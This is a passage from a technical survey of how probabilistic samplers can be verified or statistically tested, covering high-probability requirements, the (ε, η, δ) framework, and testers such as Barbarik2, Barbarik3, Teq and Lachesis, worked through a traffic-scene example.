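A sampler with a fixed seed is deterministic, so engineers can sometimes verify it like any other program. A team could generate 10,000 traffic scenes once, store them and count how often each type occurs. The safety case would then depend on the stored scenes, not on whether the sampler was correct. Engineers can also treat the seed as an input and prove that no seed produces a night scene with low sun. With a shared seed, they can replay a system's choices on a second, trusted system.

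But a deployed generator normally uses new seeds, and the traffic sampler's target applies to the outcomes across all possible seeds. Showing that 5% of seeds lead to low sun and a pedestrian requires counting those seeds or proving something about their number. A 64-bit seed has 2⁶⁴ possible values, which would take about 585 years to try at a billion per second.

It may also be wrong to require a property to hold for every seed. If a single seed leads to the hazardous output, then "the generator never produces the hazard" is false, even though a rate of one in a billion might be acceptable. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, discuss this problem for networks that compute an output from a latent variable, which is a random input usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian variable can take arbitrarily extreme values, and these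 can make the network produce garbage. They conclude that a worst-case requirement over the random draws is likely to give "meaningless or trivial results". Such a requirement will tend to be false for useful networks, or true only because it is too loose to be worth proving.

### Requirements that hold with high probability

Dvijotham and colleagues propose a requirement that treats the ordinary input and the random draw differently. The property must hold for every input x in a chosen set X, but only with high probability over the latent variable z. If f(x, z) is the network's output, the requirement is

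Pr[cᵀf(x, z) + d ≥ 0] ≤ α for every x in X.

Engineers choose c and d so that the expression in brackets is true when an output breaks the property, and α is the highest acceptable probability of this. Suppose a network generates paths for a car, x is the car's speed, and the output is the closest distance in metres to a pedestrian. With c = −1 and d = 2, the expression is true when the car comes within two metres. If α is one in a million, the probability of such a path must be at most one in a million at every speed in the set.

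It matters that the limit applies to each input separately. If the network always drives too close at one of 1,000 equally common speeds and never at the others, its average failure rate is 0.1%. That is below a limit of 1%, but a car travelling at that one speed fails every time.

The limit also applies to each use separately. If a generator violates the property 1% of the time, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent uses is about 63%, so the choice of α has to account for how often the system will run.

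This kind of requirement needs no target distribution, so it suits generators that learn from examples. However, it rules out only the outputs that break the property. A generator that always returned the same safe path would meet it, so a team that also needs variety has to require that separately.

### The (ε, η, δ) test

Where a target does exist, a team can test a sampler against it by drawing samples. Meel and colleagues define such a test with three numbers: a tolerance ε, an intolerance η and an error probability δ. The test takes the sampler, a trusted ideal sampler and one sampling problem, and has to meet two conditions:

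1. If the sampler is within ε of the target, the test returns ACCEPT with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. If the sampler is at least η away from the target, the test returns REJECT with probability at least 1 − δ.

Either verdict is allowed for a sampler between these limits. Some gap is unavoidable because distributions that are nearly the same are hard to tell apart. Distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, with 95% accuracy in both cases, takes about 27,000 flips. If the second coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, it takes about a hundred times as many. A test with no gap would have to reliably classify samplers arbitrarily close to the dividing line, and no fixed number of draws is enough for that.

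Tolerating small errors also requires more draws. According to *Replicable Uniformity Testing* (2024), if a test only has to accept the perfectly uniform distribution over n items and reject distributions beyond some fixed distance from it, the number of draws it needs grows with √n. If it must also accept every distribution up to half that distance, the number grows in proportion to n/log n, which is almost as fast as n. For a million items, √n is 1,000 and n/log n is about 72,000.

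Meel and colleagues measure ε and η differently. They define closeness (ε) multiplicatively, because existing samplers with proofs guarantee multiplicative closeness. They define farness (η) by ℓ1 distance, which is more lenient, because they wanted to reject a sampler without a proof only if it was badly wrong. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) uses total variation distance for both, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues provide one test of each type.

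The gap can be wide. In the experiments with Barbarik2 described earlier, ε was 0.1, η was 1.6 and δ was 0.2. An ℓ1 distance of 1.6 is a total variation distance of 0.8. The four-item generator in the table has relative errors of 20% and a total variation distance of 0.05, so either verdict would be allowed. Even a generator that always returned item A would have a total variation distance of only 0.75, so these settings wouldn't guarantee its rejection.

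This is partly because there are only four items. The distance for a generator that always returns the same item approaches 1 as the number of equally likely items grows. But a sampler that ignores half the items and returns the rest equally often has a distance of 0.5 however many items there are, so it also falls in the gap. A particular test may well reject such samplers in practice, but the definition alone doesn't guarantee it.

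### What ACCEPT and REJECT establish

An ACCEPT is evidence that the sampler is less than η from the target, because a sampler further away would pass at most a fraction δ of the time. It doesn't show that the sampler is within ε, since a sampler between ε and η from the target may also pass. Likewise, a REJECT is evidence that the sampler is not within ε, but doesn't show that the distance is as large as η. Chakraborty and Meel write that their original tester, Barbarik, can provide a "certificate of uniformity", but strictly, that certificate is evidence that the sampler is not far from uniform.

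All of the tests above measure farness by total variation distance or twice that distance. A sampler that produces a one-in-a-billion hazard 1% of the time could be only 0.01 from its target in total variation distance, so an ACCEPT doesn't rule out such a sampler, even in a test that defines closeness multiplicatively. A test that uses total variation distance for closeness, with ε at 0.01 or more, would be required to accept that sampler most of the time.

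An ACCEPT also depends on an assumption about how the sampler behaves on modified problems, whereas a REJECT does not. Meel and colleagues prove without any such assumption that Barbarik2 accepts close samplers, so a REJECT is equally reliable for any sampler. Their proof that it rejects far samplers assumes subquery consistency, which means that restricting the problem given to a sampler has the same effect as restricting its original output distribution in the same way. They say that nobody knows how to test for this. A safety case would rely on an ACCEPT, and therefore on this assumption.

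When Barbarik or Barbarik2 returns REJECT, it also returns something like a counterexample. This is a modified problem with only two possible answers (in terms of the original variables), on which the sampler's proportions were clearly wrong. Developers can run the sampler on it again and count the answers themselves.

The error probability δ limits how often the test rejects a sampler that is close to its target or accepts one that is far away. The probability that an accepted sampler is bad also depends on how many bad samplers people submit. Suppose a company tests 100 samplers with δ = 0.2, of which 10 are close to their targets and 90 are far away. If the test's error rate reaches this limit in both groups, it accepts 8 of the close samplers and 18 of the far ones, so 69% of the accepted samplers are bad. Taking a majority vote over 15 independent runs reduces a 20% error rate to about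 0.4%. But repetition can't settle the status of a sampler in the gap between close and far, where either answer is allowed.

A verdict also applies only to the problem on which the test ran. Barbarik2 rejected the sampler wSTS on most benchmark problems but accepted it on seven. A developer who had tested the sampler on just one of those seven might have concluded that it was sound.

### Three kinds of certificate

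Engineers can support a claim about a sampler with a proof about every output, a proof about the distribution, or the result of a statistical test. The table shows what each could establish for the traffic sampler.

| Certificate | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about every output | No seed produces night with low sun | How often each permitted scene occurs |
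| Proof about the distribution | The scene with low sun and a pedestrian has a probability of exactly 5% | Whether the chip, compiler and random numbers behave as the proof assumes |
| Statistical verdict | The running program is probably not far from its target | Small errors, rare scenes and problems that nobody tested |

*Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants* (2025) proves properties of distributions. Its proofs identify a condition on the probabilities of a program's variables taking particular values that stays true after every pass through a loop, whereas an ordinary loop proof uses a condition on the values themselves. A proof that limits the probability of a single bad event, as Dvijotham and colleagues require, is also about the distribution, but it establishes much less than a proof that the distribution fully matches a target.

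Statistical methods don't need a mathematical description of the program. *ProbTest* (2025) presents a unit-testing method for programs that use randomness, and contrasts such testing with verification methods that require a probabilistic model. Testing the deployed program could have caught a fault such as Anthropic's compiler bug, which a proof about the source code would have missed.

Dvijotham and colleagues reject sampling for their purpose because they want rigorous guarantees, and they write that "estimates do not suffice". This objection is not decisive by itself, since many users could accept the 0.1% error allowance in randomised smoothing. The harder problem is that each randomised smoothing certificate is based on draws around one image, whereas Dvijotham and colleagues want a guarantee for every input in a continuous range. No number of draws at individual inputs can provide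 that without a further argument about the inputs in between.

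## How can a black-box sampler be tested with few draws?

A statistical test can use only a limited number of draws, and the ordinary ways of using them fail on problems with 2⁷⁰ possible items. Barbarik (2019) and Barbarik2 (2020), the testers mentioned earlier, get around this by giving the sampler a modified problem with only two answers. This makes testing feasible, but nearly all the evidence then comes from problems that the sampler's users never posed.

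### Why counting outputs fails

Running the sampler many times and comparing how often each item appears with the target works for six traffic scenes, but not for very large sets of items. Suppose 2⁵⁰ items should be equally likely and a faulty sampler can return only half of them. In 10,000 draws, the chance that any item appears twice is less than one in ten million, whether the sampler is correct or faulty, so the tester will almost certainly see 10,000 different items in both cases. A tester who knew which half was missing could check whether any draws came from it, but nobody knows that in advance.

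Repeated items give the first useful evidence about a sampler. A set of m draws contains about m²/2 pairs, and two draws match with probability 1/n if the sampler is uniform over all n items, or 2/n if it is uniform over only half of them. Repeats are therefore too rare to compare until m is around √n. With a million items, 5,000 draws give about 12 repeats if the sampler covers all the items and 25 if it covers half, which is usually enough to tell the two cases apart.

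Chakraborty and Meel cite a proof that no test using only ordinary draws can do better than this. For 2⁷⁰ items, √n is 2³⁵, or about 34 billion. On one benchmark, Meel and colleagues took 6,648 seconds to test wUniGen with 89,686 draws. At that rate, 34 billion draws would take about 80 years. If the tester has no formula for the target and must compare two samplers through their draws alone, the number grows with n^(2/3), which is about 10¹⁴ for 2⁷⁰ items. Tolerating small errors raises the number almost to n, as noted earlier.

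Developers have mostly used far fewer draws. In 2018 Dutra and colleagues compared three samplers with Pearson's chi-squared test, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts. They used tens of thousands of draws per sampler and could not tell the three apart, though they warned that the test was unreliable with so few draws. On every benchmark, Barbarik later accepted one of the three samplers and rejected the other two.

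### Restricting the sampler to two items

Conditional sampling means drawing from the sampler's distribution restricted to a chosen set of items. Two groups of theorists proposed it for testing distributions and showed that the number of restricted draws needed to test for uniformity does not depend on the number of items.

To test the sampler that covers only half its items, the tester draws one item from it and one from a trusted uniform sampler, then restricts the sampler under test to that pair. The first item is always in the covered half, but about half the time the second is in the missing half and never appears in the restricted draws. A correct sampler would return each item half the time, so it would return the first item ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. Suppose the tester makes ten restricted draws for each of ten pairs and rejects the sampler if any pair yields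 only its first item. This test would catch the faulty sampler 99.9% of the time and wrongly reject a correct one about 1% of the time. It takes about a hundred draws, whether there are a thousand items or 2⁷⁰.

The test takes one item from each sampler because drawing both from the same one would miss some faults. If both came from the faulty sampler, neither could be an item that it never returns. Drawing both from the trusted sampler would miss a different fault, such as returning one particular item half the time and being otherwise uniform, because the trusted sampler would almost never pick that item out of 2⁷⁰.

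Making a program draw from only two chosen items is hard. Running the sampler normally and discarding everything else would take around 2⁶⁹ draws for each useful one. Chakraborty and Meel instead change the formula that tells a constrained sampler which items are valid, adding the condition that the answer must be one of the two.

The tester needs a sampler that accepts modified problems, but still doesn't need to read its code. The literature sometimes calls this *grey-box* access. An instruction such as AMD's RDSEED doesn't allow it, because a program can't restrict the instruction's output to two particular numbers.

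### Barbarik, the tester for uniform samplers

Chakraborty and Meel's tester, Barbarik, tests only samplers that should return every item equally often. It makes several passes, each checking for a different degree of overproduction. Mild overproduction takes many draws from each pair of items to detect. Severe overproduction of a few items takes few draws to detect in the right pair, but the tester may have to try many pairs to find that pair.

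Barbarik tested three samplers on 101 benchmark formulas with up to about 2⁹⁰ solutions, using tolerance ε = 0.6, intolerance η = 0.9 and error probability δ = 0.1. It accepted UniGen2, which has a proof of near-uniformity, on all 101 formulas after 1,729,750 draws each. It rejected Quicksampler and SearchTreeSampler on all 101 after about 250 draws. Rejection takes fewer draws because the test stops at the first bad pair of solutions, whereas acceptance requires completing every round.

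UniGen2's proven guarantee is weaker than closeness to uniform at ε = 0.6, so the test was not guaranteed to accept it. Chakraborty and Meel suggest that the sampler is better than its proof guarantees. They may be right, but a sampler that is neither ε-close to uniform nor η-far from it could also have passed.

### The steps of Barbarik2

Barbarik2 handles weighted targets. In each round, it does the following:

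1. It draws an item σ₁ from the sampler under test and an item σ₂ from the ideal sampler. If they are the same, it moves on to the next round.
2. It computes the ratio of their weights, α = wt(σ₁)/wt(σ₂). A perfect sampler restricted to the pair would return σ₁ with probability α/(1 + α).
3. It computes two reference values for that probability. The lower one, L, is the most that a sampler within tolerance could reach. The higher one, H, is a level that a far sampler must reach on some pairs. The threshold T is halfway between them.
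4. It rewrites the formula so that σ₁ and σ₂ are the only valid items.
5. It runs the sampler N times on the rewritten formula and returns REJECT if the share of σ₁ is above T.

If no round ends in rejection, Barbarik2 returns ACCEPT. The check is one-sided because σ₁ came from the sampler under test, so any item the sampler returns too often is likely to be drawn as σ₁.

The formulas for the reference values are

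L = α·lo / (1 + α·lo), with lo = (1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

H = α·hi / (1 + α·hi), with hi = 1 + (η + 6ε)/4

and the number of draws is N = 8 ln(t/δ) · H/(H − L)², where t is the number of rounds.

At the settings given earlier (ε = 0.1, η = 1.6 and δ = 0.2), Meel and colleagues report 14 rounds. Suppose σ₁ and σ₂ have equal weights, so that α = 1 and a perfect sampler would return each half the time. Then lo is 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, which makes L 0.55, and hi is 1 + 2.2/4, or 1.55, which makes H 1.55/2.55, or about 0.608. The threshold is about 0.579, and N is about 6,200. The sampler fails if σ₁ makes up 3,700 of those draws, a share of 0.597, but with 3,400, a share of 0.548, the test goes on to the next pair.

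Fourteen rounds with equal weights take about 86,000 draws. This is consistent with the published runs, in which Barbarik2 accepted wUniGen after 76,000 to roughly 100,000 draws.

### Disguising the two-item problem

A formula with only two solutions is so easy that a sampler might list both and choose between them fairly, even if it is badly biased on large problems. Barbarik2 therefore adds variables to give the formula many more solutions, each of which corresponds to one of the original two.

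It does this with a chain formula, a logical formula constructed to have an exact number of solutions, k. The recipe starts by writing k in binary. Each digit except the last becomes a connector between two variables, with "or" for 1 and "and" for 0. For k = 5 with four variables, the binary form is 0101, which gives

a₁ and (a₂ or (a₃ and a₄)).

The first variable must be true. If a₂ is also true, the last two can take any values, which gives four solutions. If a₂ is false, both of the last two must be true, which gives one more, for a total of five.

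Barbarik2 adds 12 new variables and uses k = 4,095, which is twelve 1s in binary. Every connector is then "or", so the chain formula requires at least one of the 12 variables to be true. Each of the two original items has 4,095 versions, so the rewritten formula has 8,190 solutions.

In the traffic example, the pair might be the clear daytime scene without a pedestrian (weight 0.8) and the scene with low sun and a pedestrian (weight 0.1). The sampler would receive these two scenes, each combined with 4,095 settings of 12 meaningless switches. Barbarik2 ignores the switches when it counts how often each scene is returned. Because both scenes have the same number of versions, a correct sampler should still return them in the ratio 8 to 1.

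The rewriting program also randomly picks one of the variables on which the two items differ and attaches the chain formula to it. Meel and colleagues want the rewritten formula to be hard to predict, so that a bad sampler can't do well on just these formulas, whether by chance or by tuning.

### Why far samplers fail

The settings above illustrate the proof that Barbarik2 rejects far samplers. Suppose the sampler's ℓ1 distance from the target is at least 1.6. Then the total probability of the items it returns too often is at least 0.8 higher than under the target, and the total for the remaining items is lower by the same amount.

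Items overproduced by up to 55% contribute at most 0.55 to the total excess of 0.8, because their target probabilities add up to no more than 1. Items overproduced by more than 55% must therefore contribute at least 0.25, so σ₁ is one of them with probability at least 0.25. The underproduced items lost 0.8 in total, so their target probabilities add up to at least 0.8, and σ₂ is one of them with at least that probability. A round therefore finds a revealing pair with probability at least 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

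In a revealing pair with equal weights, σ₁ makes up at least H = 1.55/2.55 of the restricted distribution. The proof shows that the count then exceeds the threshold with probability at least 0.8. Each round therefore rejects a far sampler with probability at least 0.16, and the chance that it passes all 14 rounds is at most 0.84¹⁴, or about 9%. Ten rounds would have been enough for the guaranteed 80% chance of rejection, and the formula in the published paper also gives ten. The four extra rounds don't push false rejections over the limit, because N rises slightly with the number of rounds.

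The other half of the guarantee, accepting a sampler within tolerance, is simpler. Such a sampler returns σ₁ at most 10% too often and σ₂ at most 10% too rarely, so with equal weights the share of σ₁ can't exceed 1.1/(1.1 + 0.9), or 0.55. This holds for every pair, which is a second reason for defining closeness multiplicatively. A sampler close only in total variation distance could still have a few items with badly wrong probabilities, and a single round that picked one of them could reject it. The paper's appendix gives another reason to use different measures for closeness and farness. With one measure for both, a test restricted to pairs would need a number of draws that grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

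The probability of a wrong rejection is at most 20% and should be far lower in practice. With 6,200 draws, a sampler whose true share is 0.55 would cross the threshold only if its count exceeded the expected count by about 4.6 standard errors, which happens a few times in a million.

### The cost of unequal weights

The number of draws in a round depends heavily on α. If σ₁ is 100 times as heavy as σ₂, a perfect sampler restricted to the pair returns σ₁ 99% of the time. L is then 99.19% and H is 99.36%, and telling them apart takes nearly 12 million draws instead of 6,200.

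Meel and colleagues describe this difficulty with the tilt, the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight among the valid items. In the traffic example, the weights run from 0.1 to 0.8, so the tilt is 8. They prove that the total number of draws is at most proportional to tilt²/(η(η − 6ε)³), apart from logarithmic factors. The number of items does not appear in this expression.

The limit is usually far higher than the number of draws the test uses. One benchmark had a tilt of 3,549, which allowed up to 400 billion draws, but Barbarik2 accepted wUniGen after 82,312. The rounds that use the most draws occur only when σ₂ is very light, and the ideal sampler rarely returns a light item. On a benchmark with a tilt of about 400 billion, Barbarik2 rejected each of the two samplers that could run on it after fewer than 15,000 draws.

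Step 2 requires the weights of both items, so Barbarik2 works only when the relative probability of any two items is easy to calculate. It cannot test a diffusion model whose target distribution is known only through a collection of training images.

### What the experiment found

The three samplers in the 2020 experiment were uniform samplers adapted to handle weights, also by using chain formulas. Suppose a variable should be true with probability 3/4. The adaptation adds two new variables and a formula that allows three settings of them when the original variable is true and one when it is false. A uniform sampler then makes the original variable true three times out of four. If the original sampler is close to uniform, the adapted one is close to the weighted distribution, but Meel and colleagues warn that a bad uniform sampler does not always produce a bad weighted one. Testing the original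 sampler for uniformity therefore cannot replace testing the adapted version.

| Sampler | Proof of closeness | Benchmarks it could handle | Accepted | Rejected | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wUniGen | yes | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| wQuicksampler | no | 72 | 4 | 68 | 0 |
| wSTS | no | 72 | 7 | 62 | 3 |

The verdicts match what we would expect from the proofs. Since wUniGen has a proof of closeness, its 35 acceptances check Barbarik2 as much as they check wUniGen. Many rejections took only one round, and the one with the fewest draws used 4,284.

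Meel and colleagues also estimated how long an ordinary test would take, using the published number of draws and each sampler's measured speed. For wSTS on the benchmark with the highest tilt, they estimated about 86 billion years, while Barbarik2 took 78 minutes. Barbarik2's geometric mean speed-up was about 100,000-fold for wSTS but only 58-fold for wUniGen, which could handle only the smaller problems. For wQuicksampler it was 10^20.2, but it would be below a million without three benchmarks whose estimated times were around 10^356 seconds.

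Barbarik2 can be slower than ordinary draws on small problems. The wUniGen test that took 6,648 seconds would have taken an estimated 230 seconds with ordinary draws. Barbarik2's advantage comes entirely from large problems, where counting is infeasible.

### How much an acceptance at these settings rules out

At these settings, Barbarik2 guarantees rejection with 80% confidence only for samplers whose total variation distance from the target is at least 0.8. The 35 acceptances apply only to the formulas tested, so any assurance about other formulas has to come from wUniGen's own proof.

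Barbarik2 can still catch samplers that the guarantee does not cover. It would almost certainly reject one that leaves out half the items, because each of the 14 rounds has an even chance of picking a missing item as σ₂. It would also reject the faulty traffic sampler about 93% of the time, if the fault persists when the problem changes. Most of those rejections would come from pairs in which σ₁ is the overproduced scene with low sun and no pedestrian.

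The test is likely to miss smaller omissions. If a sampler leaves out 1% of equally likely items and is otherwise uniform, each round has a 1% chance of picking one of them, and the sampler passes all 14 rounds about 87% of the time. In a safety-critical application, the missing 1% could include every dangerous case.

A team can choose stricter settings. The table uses the published formulas, except that the first row has the 14 rounds reported in the experiment. It assumes equal weights and δ = 0.2.

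| ε | η | Total variation distance covered | Rounds | Total draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 or more | 14 | 86,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 or more | 40 | 890,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 or more | 73 | 2.4 million |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 or more | 4,023 | 7 billion |

The proof requires η to be more than six times ε. A test that tolerates 10% errors therefore cannot guarantee to reject a sampler whose total variation distance is 0.3 or less. To cover small distances, the test must tolerate only very small errors, and a useful sampler with a modest guarantee might then fail the test. Seven billion draws would be impractical for a slow sampler, although the number is the same for 2⁷⁰ items as for a thousand.

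### Why test a sampler if an ideal one exists?

Barbarik2 needs an ideal sampler. Meel and colleagues argue that a developer who has one would still rather use a fast sampler, and use the ideal one to help certify it, because ideal samplers are almost always slow.

This reply is stronger than it first appears because Barbarik2 draws only one item per round from the ideal sampler, or 14 in the whole test, while the sampler under test supplies the other 86,000 or so. An ideal sampler that took an hour per draw would be too slow for a product, but it could still be used in a test that finished within a day.

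A rejection still counts if the ideal sampler is imperfect, because the ideal sampler only chooses σ₂ and the expected proportions come from the weights. No pair of valid items can push a good sampler's expected share above L, so a fault in the ideal sampler does not make a good sampler more likely to fail. Such a fault can, however, lead to a wrong acceptance. If the ideal sampler never returns the items that the tested sampler also leaves out, the test will never examine them.

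However, this reply holds only if the ideal sampler can run on the problem at least 14 times. Meel and colleagues used a program called WAPS, which could do this on their benchmarks. Developers most need a fast, unproven sampler when no exact method can handle the problem, and Barbarik2 can't test the sampler in that case.

### Does the sampler behave the same way on the rewritten problem?

Only 14 of the draws from the sampler under test come from the original formula. The rest come from rewritten formulas and are evidence about the original only if the sampler is subquery consistent. The proof that far samplers fail uses this assumption to derive the share of σ₁ in the count from the two items' original probabilities.

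The faulty traffic sampler shows how the assumption can break down, because two faults that cannot be told apart from its output on the original problem can give different test results. Suppose the fault is a wrong label on one of the six intervals that the sampler uses to pick a scene. When Barbarik2 restricts the problem to two scenes, the sampler lays out two new intervals, and both labels may be right. In that case, it returns the two scenes in the correct ratio of 8 to 1 and passes the round. If the fault is instead in code that skips any scene with both low sun and a pedestrian, the sampler will skip that scene in the restricted problem too, and it will fail.

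Chakraborty and Meel originally called this the *non-adversarial sampler assumption*, and Meel and colleagues renamed it. They expect ordinary samplers to handle restricted problems consistently because restricting a problem is such a basic operation. But they concede that some samplers may not, because Barbarik2 chooses its pairs arbitrarily, whereas the restrictions in real applications are not arbitrary.

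Their other argument is that the test did reject samplers that lack proofs. They call these results "weak evidence" for the assumption in one passage and "strong evidence" in another. "Weak" seems more accurate, because the 130 rejections show that two samplers did badly on rewritten formulas, but nobody measured whether they did equally badly on the originals. A developer could compare a sampler's behaviour on original and rewritten formulas using a problem small enough to count its solutions, but that would be limited evidence about large problems.

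The guarantee that close samplers pass needs no such assumption, but only because the paper defines a close sampler as one that is within ε on every formula, including the rewritten ones. A REJECT is therefore good evidence that the sampler is not close on every formula. However, the fault might be confined to formulas like the rewritten one, and the sampler could still be fine on the problem the developer submitted.

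A sampler can pass Barbarik's tests and still fail a harder one. *On Quantitative Testing of Samplers* (Soos, Golia and colleagues, 2022) describes a fast sampler called CMSGen, which has not been proved uniform. Its developers adapted an existing program for solving logical formulas, then repeatedly ran Barbarik and adjusted settings, such as how often the program abandons a search and starts again, until CMSGen passed every test. Soos and colleagues suspected that frequent restarts would favour solutions that are easy to find, so they changed the test's rewriting step to make one part of the formula harder to solve than the other. CMSGen failed the new test. When it restarted less often, it ran more slowly but sampled more uniformly, and only harder formulas made it fail.

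CMSGen's developers had tuned it against the test, so its acceptance was weaker evidence than the acceptance of a sampler that had not been tuned this way. Barbarik's random disguise did not prevent such tuning, because developers could improve performance on that whole family of formulas without predicting a particular one. The harder test is one of several successors to Barbarik, and *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* lists others for different kinds of sampler.

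Soos and colleagues write that an assumption like subquery consistency is probably unavoidable. Testing with ordinary draws needs no such assumption, but the √n barrier means that large problems require too many draws. Any test that uses fewer has to learn about the sampler in some other way, and if it modifies the problem, the sampler could always treat the modified version differently from the original.

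## Which other samplers can be tested, and at what cost?

Barbarik2 works only on samplers that take a logical formula as input, and it can need an impractical number of draws when the weights are very unequal. Later testers handle other kinds of sampler or need fewer draws. *Testing Probabilistic Circuits* (Pote and Meel, 2021) introduced Teq, and *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2023) introduced Barbarik3. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* introduced CubeProbeEst, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues introduced Lachesis.

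In the table, n is the number of yes/no variables in an item, and "distance" means total variation distance. The last column shows how the number of draws grows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Tester | What it tests | Restriction | Guarantee | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teq | Two probabilistic circuits | None | Accepts if the distance is at most ε, rejects if it is at least η | log(1/δ)/(η − ε)² |
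| Barbarik3 | Constrained samplers | Two items | Accepts if every probability is within ε of its target in relative terms, rejects if the distance is above η | √n/(η³(η − 11.6ε)) + n/η² |
| CubeProbeEst | Self-reducible samplers | Fixed values for some variables | Estimates the distance to within ζ | n²/ζ⁴ |
| Lachesis | Samplers of whole numbers that transform a uniform draw | An interval | Accepts if every probability is within 2ε in relative terms, rejects if the distance is at least η | Average of tilt × log²(1/probability), divided by (η − ε)⁴ |

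Flash, from 2023, tests samplers for Horn formulas, which consist of rules such as "if it is night and raining, the headlights are on". Barbarik2's disguise requires at least one of 12 extra variables to be true. This requirement is not a Horn rule, so a sampler built only for Horn formulas could not accept the rewritten problem.

### Teq and the distance formula

A probabilistic circuit is a network of simple operations that represents a distribution compactly. For many such circuits, a program can calculate the exact probability of any item, which makes it possible to measure total variation distance with few draws:

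d(P, Q) = average of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) over items x drawn from P.

In the earlier example, a generator should return each of four items 25% of the time but returns A 30% of the time and D 20%. Each A adds 1 − 0.25/0.30, or 0.167, to the total being averaged. The other items add 0 because the generator doesn't return them too often. A comes up 30% of the time, so the average is 0.05, the same distance calculated before.

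Teq draws items from one circuit, calculates each item's probability in both circuits and averages the result. The number of draws depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of possible items. Pote and Meel tried it on 375 small random circuits, whose true distances they found by brute force, and on 100 larger ones that they had altered by a known amount. Teq gave a correct verdict on all 475, in under an hour each.

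Teq compares two written models and relies on a working sampler. It could show that a learned circuit is close to the intended one, but it would not find a fault in the code that samples from that circuit. The testers below check for such faults without access to P(x), the probability that the program actually returns item x.

### Barbarik3 and unequal weights

Barbarik3 sorts items into buckets by their target probability to avoid the very unequal pairs that require so many draws in Barbarik2. One bucket holds items with probabilities between a quarter and a half, the next holds those between an eighth and a quarter, and so on. The probabilities of two items in the same bucket differ by at most a factor of two, and by Barbarik2's formula such a pair takes about 12,000 draws instead of millions.

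The test first compares how often samples from the sampler and the target fall in each bucket, and rejects the sampler if the frequencies differ too much. Otherwise, it draws items from both, forms pairs within buckets and restricts the sampler to each pair, much as Barbarik2 does.

In the traffic example, the 40% scene and the 10% scene each have their own bucket, the two 20% scenes share one, and the two 5% scenes share another. The coding error replaces one of the 5% scenes with the 10% scene, so the 10% scene's bucket receives 15% of the draws and the 5% scenes' bucket receives 5%, instead of 10% each. The first stage can detect this without restricting the sampler.

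Pote and Meel prove that the number of draws Barbarik3 needs grows at most in proportion to n, whereas Barbarik2's can grow as 4ⁿ in the worst case. In their experiments, Barbarik3 needed at least 450 times fewer draws than Barbarik2 from wSTS and 10 times fewer from wUniGen3, and it finished on at least three times as many benchmarks. The best lower bound they know of grows roughly as √n, so a test that needs even fewer draws may exist.

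Barbarik3 has to calculate exact target probabilities, while Barbarik2 needs only the ratio of two weights. Barbarik3's guarantee also requires η to be more than 11.6 times ε. Since η cannot exceed 1, ε must be below about 0.086, so Barbarik3 isn't guaranteed to accept a sampler whose probabilities are off by up to 10%, the tolerance used in the Barbarik2 experiments.

### Samplers that build their output piece by piece

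A tester often can't restrict a sampler to two chosen items when its input isn't a formula. Suppose a program draws a random order for four maintenance jobs, where job 1 must come first and job 2 must come before job 4. Three orders are valid: 1-2-3-4, 1-2-4-3 and 1-3-2-4. The tester can leave only the first two by adding the rule that job 2 comes before job 3. But in larger problems, the tester generally can't pick any two orders and add rules that leave exactly those two.

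CubeProbeEst needs only the simpler kind of restriction, called subcube conditioning, which fixes some variables and leaves the rest free. In the scheduling example, each variable records which of two jobs comes first, so fixing a variable just means adding a rule that the sampler accepts as ordinary input.

The method applies to self-reducible samplers, which choose one part of the output and then treat the rest as a smaller problem of the same kind. The formal definition also requires subquery consistency, which a faulty program might not satisfy.

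CubeProbeEst returns an estimated distance instead of a verdict, so developers can decide what is close enough. The estimate takes a lot of computation. With 70 variables and an error of 0.1, n²/ζ⁴ is 49 million before constants, and halving the error multiplies that figure by 16.

Much of this work goes into estimating P(x) for each item drawn. A tester can do this by multiplying conditional probabilities, estimating each one by fixing the earlier variables and counting draws. In the traffic example, 25% of scenes are at night, no night scene has low sun, and 20% of night scenes include a pedestrian, so the night scene with a pedestrian has probability 0.25 × 1 × 0.2, or 5%.

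In *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, Adar (2026) reports that a 2025 method by Meel, Kumar and Pote needs about n³/ε² restricted draws per item to estimate the item's probability to within a fraction ε. The method works for items that together make up most of the probability. Researchers can use these estimates to find the distance between two samplers, even if neither has a known formula. Adar reduces the number of draws per item to n²/ε² and proves that no method that fixes variables in order can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

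A rough calculation gives the same growth as for CubeProbeEst. Random errors in n factors combine to about √n times the error in one, so each factor must be accurate to about ε/√n. That takes about n/ε² draws per factor, or n²/ε² for all n factors. Estimating a distance to within ε takes about 1/ε² items, for a total of about n²/ε⁴ draws. Adar's limit applies to estimating individual probabilities, so a test that doesn't estimate them, such as Barbarik3, can need fewer draws.

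### How Lachesis restricts a sampler of whole numbers

Many standard samplers return a whole number with no upper limit, such as a count of arrivals. They usually start from a number U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and transform it. The geometric sampler, for instance, returns the number of attempts needed for a first success when each attempt succeeds with probability p. It computes

log(1 − U)/log(1 − p), rounded up.

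With p = 0.2, any U between 0 and 0.2 gives 1, any U between 0.2 and 0.36 gives 2, and U = 0.5 gives 4.

Lachesis uses interval conditioning, which restricts the output to the whole numbers from a to b. Larger values of U never give smaller results, so the program only has to restrict U to the range from 1 − (1 − p)^(a−1) to 1 − (1 − p)^b. In the example, the modified program draws U between 0.36 and 0.672 to get only 3, 4 or 5. A correct sampler then returns 3 about 41% of the time, 4 about 33% and 5 about 26%, the same relative proportions as in its ordinary output.

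Binomial samplers, which draw the number of successes in a fixed number of attempts, and Poisson samplers, which draw counts of random events, have no convenient formula of this kind. They typically transform U into a draw from a simpler distribution, then either accept that draw or try again. The acceptance probabilities correct for the difference between the two distributions. Lachesis restricts the initial draw and leaves the acceptance step in place.

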